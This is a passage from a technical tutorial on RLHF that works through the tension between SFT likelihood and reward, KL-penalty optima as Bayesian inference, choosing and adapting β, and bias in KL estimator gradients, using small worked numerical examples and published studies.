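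That step raised the mean reward by 0.139 and lowered the average log-likelihood of the SFT answers by 0.025 nats. A step one tenth as large would have raised the reward by about 0.014 and lowered the log-likelihood by about 0.0002 nats, because the change in reward is proportional to the step size and the change in log-likelihood to its square. Early in a run that starts from a well-fitted SFT model, reward therefore rises with almost no loss of likelihood, and a practitioner who checks the SFT loss only in the first few updates may conclude that no conflict exists.

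If SFT has not fitted the data well, the two gradients can agree at first. Suppose SFT left the policy with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 for answers A, B and C, which is too much on A, the most common answer. Both gradients then lower the probability of A and raise the probabilities of B and C, and their cosine similarity is 0.98. The agreement ends once the policy moves past the frequencies in the data.

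### The optimum under a KL penalty

With the KL penalty, the effective reward of response $i$ is $a_i = r_i - \beta \log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref},i})$. The gradient keeps its earlier form, $\pi_i(a_i - \bar a)$, so it becomes zero when every response has the same effective reward, $c$. Solving $r_i - \beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref},i}) = c$ for the policy gives the reweighted reference model introduced earlier:

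$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref},i}\, e^{r_i/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_j \pi_{\text{ref},j}\, e^{r_j/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example the reference model is the SFT model, which equals p. At β = 1, the weights before normalising are 0.6, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. They add up to 2.154, which gives the first row of the next table. The likelihood cost is the fall in the average log-likelihood of the SFT answers, which equals KL(p‖π).

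| β | Optimal policy (A, B, C) | Mean reward | Likelihood cost, nats | KL(π‖π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.002, 0.052, 0.946 | 1.94 | 3.75 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | about 0, 0.0001, 0.9999 | 2.00 | 12.70 | 2.30 |

The last two columns start close together and then separate. KL(π‖π_ref), which PPO penalises and most runs log, cannot exceed 2.30 nats in this example, the value it reaches when the policy always answers C. The drop in log-likelihood has no upper limit, so it can still be growing fast after the KL curve has levelled off.

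Reinforcement learning increases the SFT loss by $\log Z - \mathbb{E}_p[r]/\beta$. In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove this formula for any number of prompts and responses. They also show that the increase is never negative, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. It is zero only if, for each prompt, every response the SFT model can produce has the same reward. The theorem assumes that the SFT model matches its data exactly, both stages draw prompts from the same distribution, and reinforcement learning reaches its optimum.

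The formula also implies that the improvement in the penalised objective at the optimum equals β times the fall in log-likelihood, since the objective starts at $\mathbb{E}_p[r]$ and reaches $\beta \log Z$. At β = 0.25, the objective rises by 0.94 and the log-likelihood falls by 0.94/0.25 ≈ 3.75 nats. At β = 0.02, an improvement of one point would imply a loss of 50 nats per answer, or half a nat per token in a 100-token answer. The equality holds only at the optimum, so it is a poor predictor for a run that stops well short of it.

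Niu and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, using a dataset of sentences labelled for grammatical acceptability. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised the SFT loss, and SFT after reinforcement learning lowered the reward. The experiment shows that the effect occurs, but it provides little evidence about the effect's size in a chat model because it covered only one small model and one narrow task. A higher SFT loss also does not necessarily mean a worse assistant. In the example, the policy loses likelihood because it stops giving the answer people like least.

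### A likelihood term instead of the penalty

The alternative is to drop the KL penalty and add the likelihood itself to the reward, with weight γ. In PPO-ptx the added text comes from the pretraining corpus. Here it is the SFT answers to the same prompt, so that the two constraints are comparable. Setting the sum of the gradients to zero gives

$$\pi_i (r_i - \bar r) + \gamma (p_i - \pi_i) = 0$$

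Dividing by $\pi_i$ and writing λ for $\bar r + \gamma$ (this λ has nothing to do with the one in advantage estimation), we get

$$r_i + \gamma \frac{p_i}{\pi_i} = \lambda, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{\gamma\, p_i}{\lambda - r_i}$$

The right value of λ is the one that exceeds every reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. With γ = 0.25, λ is about 2.029, and the optimal policy assigns probabilities of about 0.07, 0.07 and 0.85.

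*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) derives the same formula in a different field. It analyses AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, where p is the network's first guess at good moves and r is the estimated value of each move. The analysis also proves that λ is at most the highest reward plus γ, which gives every response a minimum probability:

$$\pi_i \ge \frac{\gamma\, p_i}{\gamma + r_{\max} - r_i}$$

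For A, the minimum is 0.25 × 0.6/2.25, or about 0.067. This minimum falls roughly in inverse proportion to the reward gap. Under the KL penalty, a response's probability relative to the best response's falls exponentially with the gap.

Equal values of β and γ are not equally strict, so it is fairer to compare policies with the same mean reward:

| Constraint | Optimal policy (A, B, C) | Mean reward | Likelihood cost, nats | KL(π‖p), nats |
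|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β ≈ 0.38 | 0.024, 0.172, 0.804 | 1.78 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| Likelihood term, γ = 0.25 | 0.074, 0.073, 0.853 | 1.78 | 1.47 | 1.57 |

Each constraint necessarily does better on its own measure. The likelihood term keeps three times as much probability on A, the response that reward training has made rare, and the extra probability comes from B.

The equation with λ explains the difference. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes this kind of optimum as the policy that equalizes, across all actions, the sum of estimated value and a bonus for being neglected. Under the likelihood term, the bonus is $\gamma p_i/\pi_i$, which is inversely proportional to the policy's probability. Under the KL penalty, it is $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{ref},i}/\pi_i)$, which grows only logarithmically as that probability falls. With a weight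 of 0.25, the bonus before weighting must be 8 higher for A than for C to offset the two-point gap between them. The likelihood term meets this requirement because p/π is 8.12 for A and 0.12 for C. Under the KL penalty, the *logarithm* of the ratio must be 8 higher, so the ratio itself must be about 2,980 times as large.

Sampling widens the gap in practice because the KL penalty uses only the policy's own responses. At the β = 0.25 optimum, A has a probability of 0.002, so it appears about once in a batch of 512 responses, compared with about 307 times in a batch of 512 SFT answers. However, the likelihood term protects responses according to how often people wrote them, regardless of quality. A is the worst of the three answers, so a developer may want training to remove it.

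### Competition for probability and interference between texts

In the example, the gradients conflict because giving more probability to one answer leaves less for the others, so no policy can both match the SFT frequencies and earn the highest reward. Only changing the reward or the written answers can remove this conflict. A larger network or a better optimiser would not help.

Likelihood on pretraining text doesn't compete with reward for the same probability, because the probabilities after a chat prompt and those after the opening of a web page each add up to one separately. If the model stored a separate set of logits for every context, the reward gradient would change only the logits for the chat prompt, and the likelihood gradient only those for the web page. The inner product of the gradients would then be zero, and both objectives could reach their best values.

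In a real network, shared weights link the two texts. The simplest case is a model whose last layer multiplies a feature vector $\phi$, which represents the context, by a weight matrix $W$. Let $u$ be the gradient with respect to the logits. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then the product $u\phi^\top$, and the inner product of the reward gradient on the chat prompt with the likelihood gradient on the web page is

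$$(u_{\text{chat}} \cdot u_{\text{web}})\,(\phi_{\text{chat}} \cdot \phi_{\text{web}})$$

The two gradients interfere only if their feature vectors overlap and both objectives act on some of the same logits. If the feature vectors are at right angles, training on the chat prompt doesn't affect predictions on the web page. If the vectors overlap positively, the gradients conflict whenever the two objectives push the same logits in opposite directions.

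Suppose the same three continuations follow the web page with the same frequencies, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the feature vectors of the web page and the chat prompt have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. The reward step in the example then moves the web page's logits half as far as the chat prompt's. Likelihood on the web page falls by 0.006 nats, a quarter of the drop on the chat prompt, although the reward model never scored a web page. Unlike the loss from competition, this loss is avoidable. The two feature vectors point in different directions, so some matrix $W$ gives the rewarded behaviour on the chat prompt and the original frequencies on the web page. Training needs web text in the data to find such a matrix.

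This is why a pretraining mix can recover some losses while barely reducing reward, whereas a likelihood term on SFT answers to the same prompts must reduce it. The alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues found on public benchmarks is probably mostly interference, since the reward scored answers to users' prompts, not performance on those benchmarks. In a real network, training changes every layer, including those that compute the features, so the size and even the sign of the overlap have to be measured.

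Because of this distinction, it is also useful for practitioners to check where the loss rises. If it rises on SFT answers to the training prompts, at least part of the rise is an expected result of optimizing for reward. If it rises on unrelated pretraining text, the model is getting worse at predicting that text, which was not necessary for raising the reward.

### The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

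The KL-penalised optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, with a prior (the reference model) multiplied by the strength of the evidence ($e^{r/\beta}$) and normalised. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is the right way to understand the method. In their view, RLHF updates a distribution over responses using evidence about which ones are good, rather than searching for the best response.

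The derivation starts from an event, such as a response being inoffensive, and sets the probability of the event given the response to $e^{r}$. This requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example meets this condition without changing the optimal policy. The event then has probability 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C. If we sample responses from the SFT model and keep each one with its event probability, about 29% remain. The shares of A, B and C among these are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which match their probabilities under the optimal policy at β = 1.

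A trained policy can only approximate this *posterior* distribution. Using Jensen's inequality, Korbak and colleagues show that the log probability of the event is at least the penalised reward:

$$\log P(\text{event}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The difference between the two sides is KL(π‖π_⋆), the distance from the policy to the posterior. In the example, the left side is −1.23 and the right side starts at −1.5. Training on the penalised reward therefore reduces this distance, a method statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of the proof with β explicit, in which the objective equals a constant minus β times the distance to the posterior. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes this divergence from the one in the penalty, which measures distance from the prior.

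The Bayesian reading also explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always produces a single top-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues note that this holds even if the reward is perfect and the policy has explored every possibility. The loss of variety therefore comes from the objective itself rather than from a failure of optimisation.

Filtering the SFT model's samples separates the two kinds of conflict, since it produces the same distribution as ideal training without changing any weights. The filtered system still assigns the SFT answers 0.27 nats less log-likelihood, because competition for probability follows from the target distribution itself. Its predictions on web pages are unaffected by interference, which comes only from changing the weights, so they stay the same.

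The lost likelihood may still be harmful, because a Bayesian update depends on the quality of its evidence, and β sets how much that evidence counts. At β = 1, the update favours C over A by a factor of 7.4, which matches the odds that a person prefers C. At β = 0.25, the factor is 7.4 to the fourth power, or about 2,980, as if the same comparison had been counted as four independent pieces of evidence. At β = 0.02, it would be counted fifty times. A small β therefore turns an ordinary preference in the data into near-certainty in the policy, and it amplifies any error in the reward model in the same way.

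The equivalence also describes the policy at convergence, which real runs may never reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian result but adds that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping a run once it reaches a chosen KL divergence. A policy from a run stopped early is partway to the posterior and may not equal the posterior for any β.

Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a KL term makes models degenerate, while a method that minimises forward KL to a similar target, and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, performs comparably. This is good evidence that a sensible target distribution matters, but weaker evidence against reinforcement learning, because the penalised objective and its gradients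 are the same whether or not we call it reinforcement learning.

They acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β and doesn't yet explain why reward in one set of experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL divergence. The closed-form optimum does give such a relation when β is large. The gain in mean reward is then approximately $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, where σ is the standard deviation of rewards under the reference model. For the example at β = 1, this formula predicts a gain of 0.52, and the true gain is 0.56. It may not explain the curves from real runs, because those runs may not stay close enough to these optima.

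### Does a single objective remove the conflict?

In *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) write SFT and reinforcement learning as parts of one objective, the expected reward minus a coefficient times KL(demonstrations‖policy). Its gradient is the sum of a reward gradient and a likelihood gradient. They conclude that a model can train on both "without intrinsic conflict", which seems to contradict the argument above.

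Their objective is the one with the likelihood term above, apart from a constant, so the example can test the claim. The objective certainly exists and has a well-defined optimum. At γ = 0.25, the two gradients at that optimum are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient | −0.132 | −0.057 | 0.188 |
| Likelihood gradient × 0.25 | 0.132 | 0.057 | −0.188 |

At the optimum of a weighted sum of reward and likelihood, the two weighted gradients must cancel, so unless both are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. This holds for any network, as long as both objectives are smooth and the sum has no other terms. The cosine of −0.94 found earlier depends on using logits as the parameters. Combining reward and likelihood into a single objective sets how much of one to trade for the other, but it doesn't remove the tradeoff.

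Lv and colleagues also state that every gradient estimator in their framework should improve the common objective, given enough samples and suitable assumptions about the data. The likelihood gradient does not do this at the policy the example reaches after one reward step. A small step along that gradient would raise the weighted likelihood by 0.005 and lower the expected reward by 0.051 per unit of step size, so the common objective would fall.

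The result depends heavily on the assumptions about the data. If people had written only C, the best answer, the cosine between the two gradients at the starting policy would be 0.65. Lv and colleagues work on mathematics, where the demonstrations are worked solutions and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so both signals usually favour correct solutions. The gradients can still conflict. For example, if the policy gives the demonstrated solution a probability of 0.01, a different correct solution 0.8 and a wrong answer 0.19, the likelihood gradient raises the probability of the demonstrated solution mostly by lowering that of the other correct solution, and its cosine with the reward gradient is about −0.3.

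The Hybrid Post-Training algorithm largely avoids this conflict. For each question, the policy generates eight answers. With the Qwen models, training uses SFT on that question if all eight are wrong and reinforcement learning if at least one is right, so it never adds the two gradients on the same question at the same step. When all eight answers are wrong, they also have equal rewards, so the estimated reward gradient is zero and can't oppose the SFT gradient.

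Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored as follows:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 44.5 |
| GRPO, a variant of PPO that replaces the critic with the average score of several answers to one prompt | 43.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5 |
| SRFT, which combines both losses in one stage | 44.2 |
| Hybrid Post-Training | 52.7 |

These results strongly support choosing the right signal for each question. They don't show that the signals agree, and the low score of SRFT, which Lv and colleagues had to reimplement, doesn't support the idea that simply adding the losses is harmless. Switching signals between questions also doesn't prevent interference, because training on different questions still updates the same weights.

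*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes a different argument for unifying the two objectives. It shows that SFT is reinforcement learning with an implicit reward, which is one divided by the written answer's probability if the policy reproduces that answer and zero otherwise. It concludes that training with both objectives "collapses" to reinforcement learning. Averaged over the SFT data, the implicit reward of response $i$ is $p_i/\pi_i$, the same ratio that appeared as a bonus above. After the first reward step in the example, it is 1.23 for A and 0.78 for B and C. The implicit reward therefore ranks A first while the preference reward ranks it last, so the two objectives can reward opposite things even though both are forms of reinforcement learning.

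The theorem of Niu and colleagues is compatible with the framework of Lv and colleagues. Niu and colleagues prove that optimising the reward from an SFT optimum makes the SFT loss worse, and Lv and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of the two can be optimised. Their advice is also similar, since both groups recommend optimising the stages jointly.

A joint problem can also include learning the reward. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fit the reward model to both demonstrations and comparisons. They require the policy to be optimal for the reward under a KL penalty, and choose the reward so that the policy makes the demonstrations likely and the reward predicts people's comparisons. If the demonstrations contain information about quality that a small set of comparisons missed, this corrects the reward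 and reduces the conflict. It would help less in the three-response example because, with the SFT model as the reference, equal rewards fit the demonstrations best, while rewards of 0, 1 and 2 fit the comparisons best. The method also needs its own coefficient to set how much weight the demonstrations get.

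## Setting the penalty for leaving the reference model

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for including the KL penalty. It keeps responses varied, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style experiments, it also kept continuations coherent and on topic, which was necessary because people judged only style. The right settings depend on which of these reasons apply to a run.

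### Choosing the reference model

At the optimum, two answers with equal scores keep the relative frequencies they had under the reference model. If the reward model can't detect a fault, training doesn't make that fault rarer among equally scored answers. So the reference model should already give good answers some of the time and have few faults that the reward model doesn't penalize. It should also be close to the model that generated the answers people compared, since the reward model is most reliable on answers like those.

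Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate reference model for InstructGPT instead of using the SFT model trained for 16 passes over the example answers. They trained it for two passes, with 10% pretraining data mixed in because they found that this helped PPO. They chose its learning rate for low loss on both the example answers and pretraining text, whereas they selected the other SFT models by reward model score. The policy started from this model, which still predicted ordinary text fairly well, and the penalty kept the policy close to it.

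Sampling temperature also affects the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues divided the initial model's logits by 0.7 for most tasks and 0.5 for news summaries, which concentrates probability on likely tokens, and used the sharpened model as both starting policy and reference. If a program sharpens only the policy or only the reference, their log-ratios are not zero at the start, and the penalty pushes the policy to undo the difference.

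### Choosing β

Ouyang and colleagues used human ratings to compare values of the KL coefficient β. The ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and at 2. These runs included the pretraining mix, so the poor result at β = 0 suggests that maximizing likelihood on pretraining text can't replace the KL penalty. The KL penalty can't replace the pretraining mix either, because a larger β did not restore the abilities that the mix recovers.

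The best values of β look small because the penalty adds up over every token, while the answer is scored only once. If a policy drifts by 0.1 nats per token, a 300-token answer has a log-ratio of 30 nats. At β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.6 points of reward, and a better answer can easily raise the score by more than that. At β = 2 the penalty is 60 points, so the policy can hardly move away from the SFT model.

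β also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by 10. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their rewards to a variance of 1 on the initial model's samples, then used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. A value copied from another project means little without that project's reward scale and typical response length.

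It is usually better to try several values of β, each two or three times the last, and compare the results by independent ratings. The reward model's score can't be used to choose β, because a smaller β allows a higher score at the optimum whether or not the answers are better. The penalised reward can't be used either, because its formula changes with β.

It also helps to plot reward against KL divergence for each run. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward, which let them estimate the best possible reward at each KL divergence by reweighting samples from the initial model. After 2 million episodes, PPO's reward was well below this optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. A run can therefore move away from the reference model without gaining as much reward as that divergence allows, and changing β would not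 fix this.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports a roughly linear relation between reward and the square root of KL divergence. On such a curve, doubling the gain in reward takes four times the divergence. If a policy gains 1 point at 5 nats, it needs 20 nats for a gain of 2 and 80 for a gain of 4. The reward here is the reward model's score, so the relation can't show where people would stop seeing an improvement.

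### Fixed or adaptive β

Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

$$e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

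With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 11, the error $e$ is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the most the controller can change it in one update. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 updates.

This slowness protects β from noisy measurements, but the controller can react too late. If the policy drifts quickly, β is still small when the divergence passes the target. β then keeps rising while the divergence stays above the target, even if the policy is already moving back toward the reference model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes PPO runs that may show this effect. With an adaptive β starting at 0.05, the reward began to fall partway through training because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. Without KL control,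 PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher divergence.

A controller is most useful for comparing seeds or reward models at equal divergence. In a single production run, a fixed β keeps the objective the same throughout, so a fall in the penalised reward is a clear warning. With a controller, the penalised reward may fall only because β has risen.

### How much drift to allow

A controller needs a target, and published figures vary widely. Ziegler and colleagues used 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment, which is about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token for their 24-token continuations. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), which used PPO to train a model to write in several styles at once, reports starting an adaptive β between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarding any run that ended above 20 nats. That limit was based on experience rather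 than a controlled test, as larger divergences had coincided with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, arrived at a budget of about 0.3 per token. They trained Mistral and four Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters for safety with GRPO, then fine-tuned them at various learning rates on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as the models moved away from their safety-trained versions. Near 0.3 per token, the helpfulness reward almost collapsed in every model, although larger models generally kept more of their reward.

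This budget applies to drift from the policy that preference training produced, so it doesn't limit how far PPO may move from the SFT model. The sentiment policy of Ziegler and colleagues had a target above 0.3 per token, and people still strongly preferred its continuations.

There is also a mathematical reason not to use the same limit for every task. Sabbaghi and colleagues show that, for small drifts, the lowest mean reward within a KL divergence of ρ is about $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations of the reward below the current mean. The square-root relation thus applies to falls in reward as well as gains. The size of the possible fall depends on how much rewards vary between answers, which differs between tasks.

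### Estimating KL divergence from samples

A program can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates KL(π‖π_ref) from sampled tokens. Three estimators are common. If $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the sampled token, they are

$$k_1 = -\log q, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log q)^2, \qquad k_3 = q - 1 - \log q$$

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true divergence is 0.144 nats.

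| Sampled token | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| Second | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average under the policy | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The averages of $k_1$ and $k_3$ are exact, so both estimators are *unbiased*, while the average of $k_2$ is slightly too high. The variance of $k_3$ is also less than a hundredth of $k_1$'s. The extra term in $k_3$, $q-1$, averages to zero under the policy and cancels much of the noise.

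This advantage can disappear when the policy drifts. If the policy gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference model gives each 0.5, then $q$ is 5 for the second token, and $k_3$ has a slightly higher variance than $k_1$. $k_3$ is still usually the better choice for logging moderate divergences, but an estimator that measures the divergence well may work poorly as a penalty.

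### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO for language models traditionally subtracts $\beta k_1$ from the reward, as in the earlier worked example. GRPO popularized adding $\beta k_3$ to the loss and differentiating it directly. The two methods are not equivalent. Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* why an unbiased estimate of the divergence can have a biased gradient.

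The average of an estimator $k$ depends on the policy in two ways, because the policy decides which tokens appear and its probabilities also enter the formula for each token. The gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\, \nabla \log \pi]$$

When the estimator is in the loss, automatic differentiation holds the sampled tokens fixed and computes only the first part. When the estimator is in the reward, the policy gradient uses it as a fixed number and computes only the second. For the two-token example, the true gradient of the divergence with respect to the first token's logit is 0.275. The six combinations give:

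| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 0.275 |
| $k_2$ | 0.275 | 0.040 |
| $k_3$ | 0.250 | 0.025 |

If the penalty is applied in only one place, only $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss give the correct gradient. With $k_1$ in the loss, the average gradient is zero for any policy, so the term adds noise without penalizing KL. Although $k_2$ is a biased estimator, its gradient in the loss is right because differentiating the square produces the log-ratio times $\nabla\log\pi$. Using $k_3$ in both places also works, since its gradient contributions, 0.250 and 0.025, add up to the true value.

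With $k_3$ in the loss, the gradient is that of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which Tang and Munos call "reverse". They consider this result an accident of the formula. Multiplying the term $q-1$ by any constant leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the gradient by the same constant, so the strength of the penalty comes from a term added only to reduce noise.

The mistake changes the optimal policy. In a problem with a single choice, the new optimum has the same form as the one for the likelihood term in the three-response example, with the reference model in place of the SFT answers. With a coefficient of 0.25, answer A therefore keeps a probability of about 0.07 instead of 0.002. That may be useful for preserving variety, but it is not the optimum of the written objective.

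Putting $k_3$ in the reward is worse. In the drifted example, with a policy of 0.9 and 0.1 and a reference of 0.5 each, $k_3$ is 0.14 for the first token and 2.39 for the second. The second token is already too rare, and the larger penalty makes it rarer still. The penalty's gradient for the first token's logit is −0.20 instead of the true 0.20, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model. $k_1$ avoids this because it is negative for tokens that the policy produces less often than the reference model does, so the policy gets a bonus for producing them.

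Adding a penalty to the loss token by token has another limitation in long responses. Each token affects the divergence at its own position and also changes the context for every later token, but the penalty's gradient includes only the first effect. If an unusual opening leads to a passage where the policy and the reference model disagree strongly, the gradient for the opening doesn't include that later divergence. A penalty in the reward does account for it, because each token's return includes the later penalties, although PPO's advantage estimates reflect distant penalties mainly through the critic.

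Where the penalty is applied also matters when a program divides advantages by their standard deviation. If the penalty is part of the reward, the division scales both equally, but if the penalty is in the loss, the division scales only the reward term. In that second case, a batch whose advantages have a standard deviation of 0.1 has its reward gradient multiplied by 10 while the penalty stays the same, which amounts to dividing β by 10 for that batch.

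### What the experiments found

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on problems with 100 possible answers, where they could calculate the exact optimum. With the correct gradient, the policy moved closer to the KL-regularised optimum, and more samples per update brought it closer still. With $k_1$ or $k_3$ in the loss, the policy got no closer to that optimum.

In their first test on a language model, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. The correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss gave nearly the same reward at equal KL divergence, probably because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the forward and reverse divergences are nearly equal. In a second test, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them, which started large. $k_3$ in the loss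 made little progress, the correct token-level gradient did better, and gradients that included the effect on later tokens did best.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1:

| Penalty | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
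| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Biased | Stable |

They attribute the collapses with $k_3$ in the reward to high bias and variance. The reversed gradient in the drifted example is a likely mechanism, since it would cause any drift to grow.

Of the two stable methods, $k_1$ in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the advantage was about 16% on mathematics and 4% outside it, so the results don't show that a correct gradient is especially helpful for generalisation. The comparison also used the same β for both methods without matching their KL divergence. The same β can restrain a policy more or less depending on where the penalty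 is placed, which may explain some of the gap and would fit the similar curves that Tang and Munos found.

All these experiments used rewards that a program can check, but the gradient formulas hold for any reward. A policy trained on a preference reward with a small β can drift far enough for the differences to matter, so $k_1$ in the reward is the safer default for RLHF. Training libraries offer several combinations, so it helps to check the configuration before tuning β. If KL divergence barely changes when β increases tenfold, the penalty may be $k_1$ in the loss.

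### Resetting the reference model

Some runs periodically replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy. This resets the penalty to zero, so the policy can move further from the original reference model for the same penalty.

The closed-form optimum shows how much further. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the first round multiplies the original model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the second multiplies the result by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $n$ rounds,

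$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,n\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum of a single run with a penalty of β/$n$. In the three-response example, four rounds at β = 1 end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.25. The probability of answer A falls from 0.28 after the first round to 0.002 after the fourth. Resetting on a fixed schedule therefore gradually weakens the penalty.

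Shah and colleagues cite work by Bartoldson and colleagues (2025) in which regularly resetting the reference model closed the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty. Those runs used checkable rewards. With a learned reward, each reset moves the reference model towards text unlike the examples people judged to train the reward model. A reset is easier to justify after the reward model has trained on human comparisons of the current policy's answers. Divergence from the original SFT model is still worth logging, because divergence from the latest reference model is small after every reset, however far the policy has moved from the original.

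### Dropping the penalty

Some recent methods for training models to reason use no KL penalty. Yu and colleagues (2025), cited by Shah and colleagues, argue that removing it lets the policy explore more and saves the memory a reference model needs. Shah and colleagues' own results partly support this. Lower values of β gave better mathematics scores, and when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty did best.

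The type of reward explains part of this result. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model is right 10% of the time. With the penalty, training can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most $e^{1/\beta}$. The best achievable accuracy is then about 23% at β = 1, 76% at β = 0.3 and over 99.9% at β = 0.1. The penalty itself limits accuracy when β is large, so poor scores at large values are little evidence about how small values perform.

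A small penalty coefficient should subtract almost nothing from the reward at the optimum. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, a policy that is always right and keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers has a divergence of only −log 0.1, or 2.3 nats per response. In practice the penalty may still slow learning, because it applies to every change in wording during training, including changes that don't affect correctness.

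The penalty was sometimes useful even with checkable rewards. Shah and colleagues also trained models asynchronously, on responses from older versions of the policy. On a number puzzle, runs without a penalty became unstable, while those with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stayed stable at β = 0.005.

The case for dropping the penalty is much weaker for a learned preference reward. A reliable checker gives the right result however unusual the response is, and once every answer is correct, drifting further earns no more reward. With a preference reward, the policy can nearly always find an answer that scores a little higher, and the score becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the text people compared. The policy can also lose more variety and coherence, because a preference reward usually ranks one acceptable answer above another, whereas a checker gives all correct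 answers the same reward.

Setting β = 0 also saves memory when the reward comes from human preferences, but InstructGPT's poor human ratings at that setting suggest that it makes the answers much worse. A small penalty is a sensible default for preference rewards, though it may give little protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that it occasionally overrates an answer by a very large amount.

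## Lost abilities and the pretraining mix

In Ouyang and colleagues' first experiments with PPO, people preferred the trained models' answers, but the models became worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension and at translating French. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus its score after alignment training, so the size of the tax depends on the tests. Ouyang and colleagues introduced the pretraining mix to reduce this tax.

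### What InstructGPT lost

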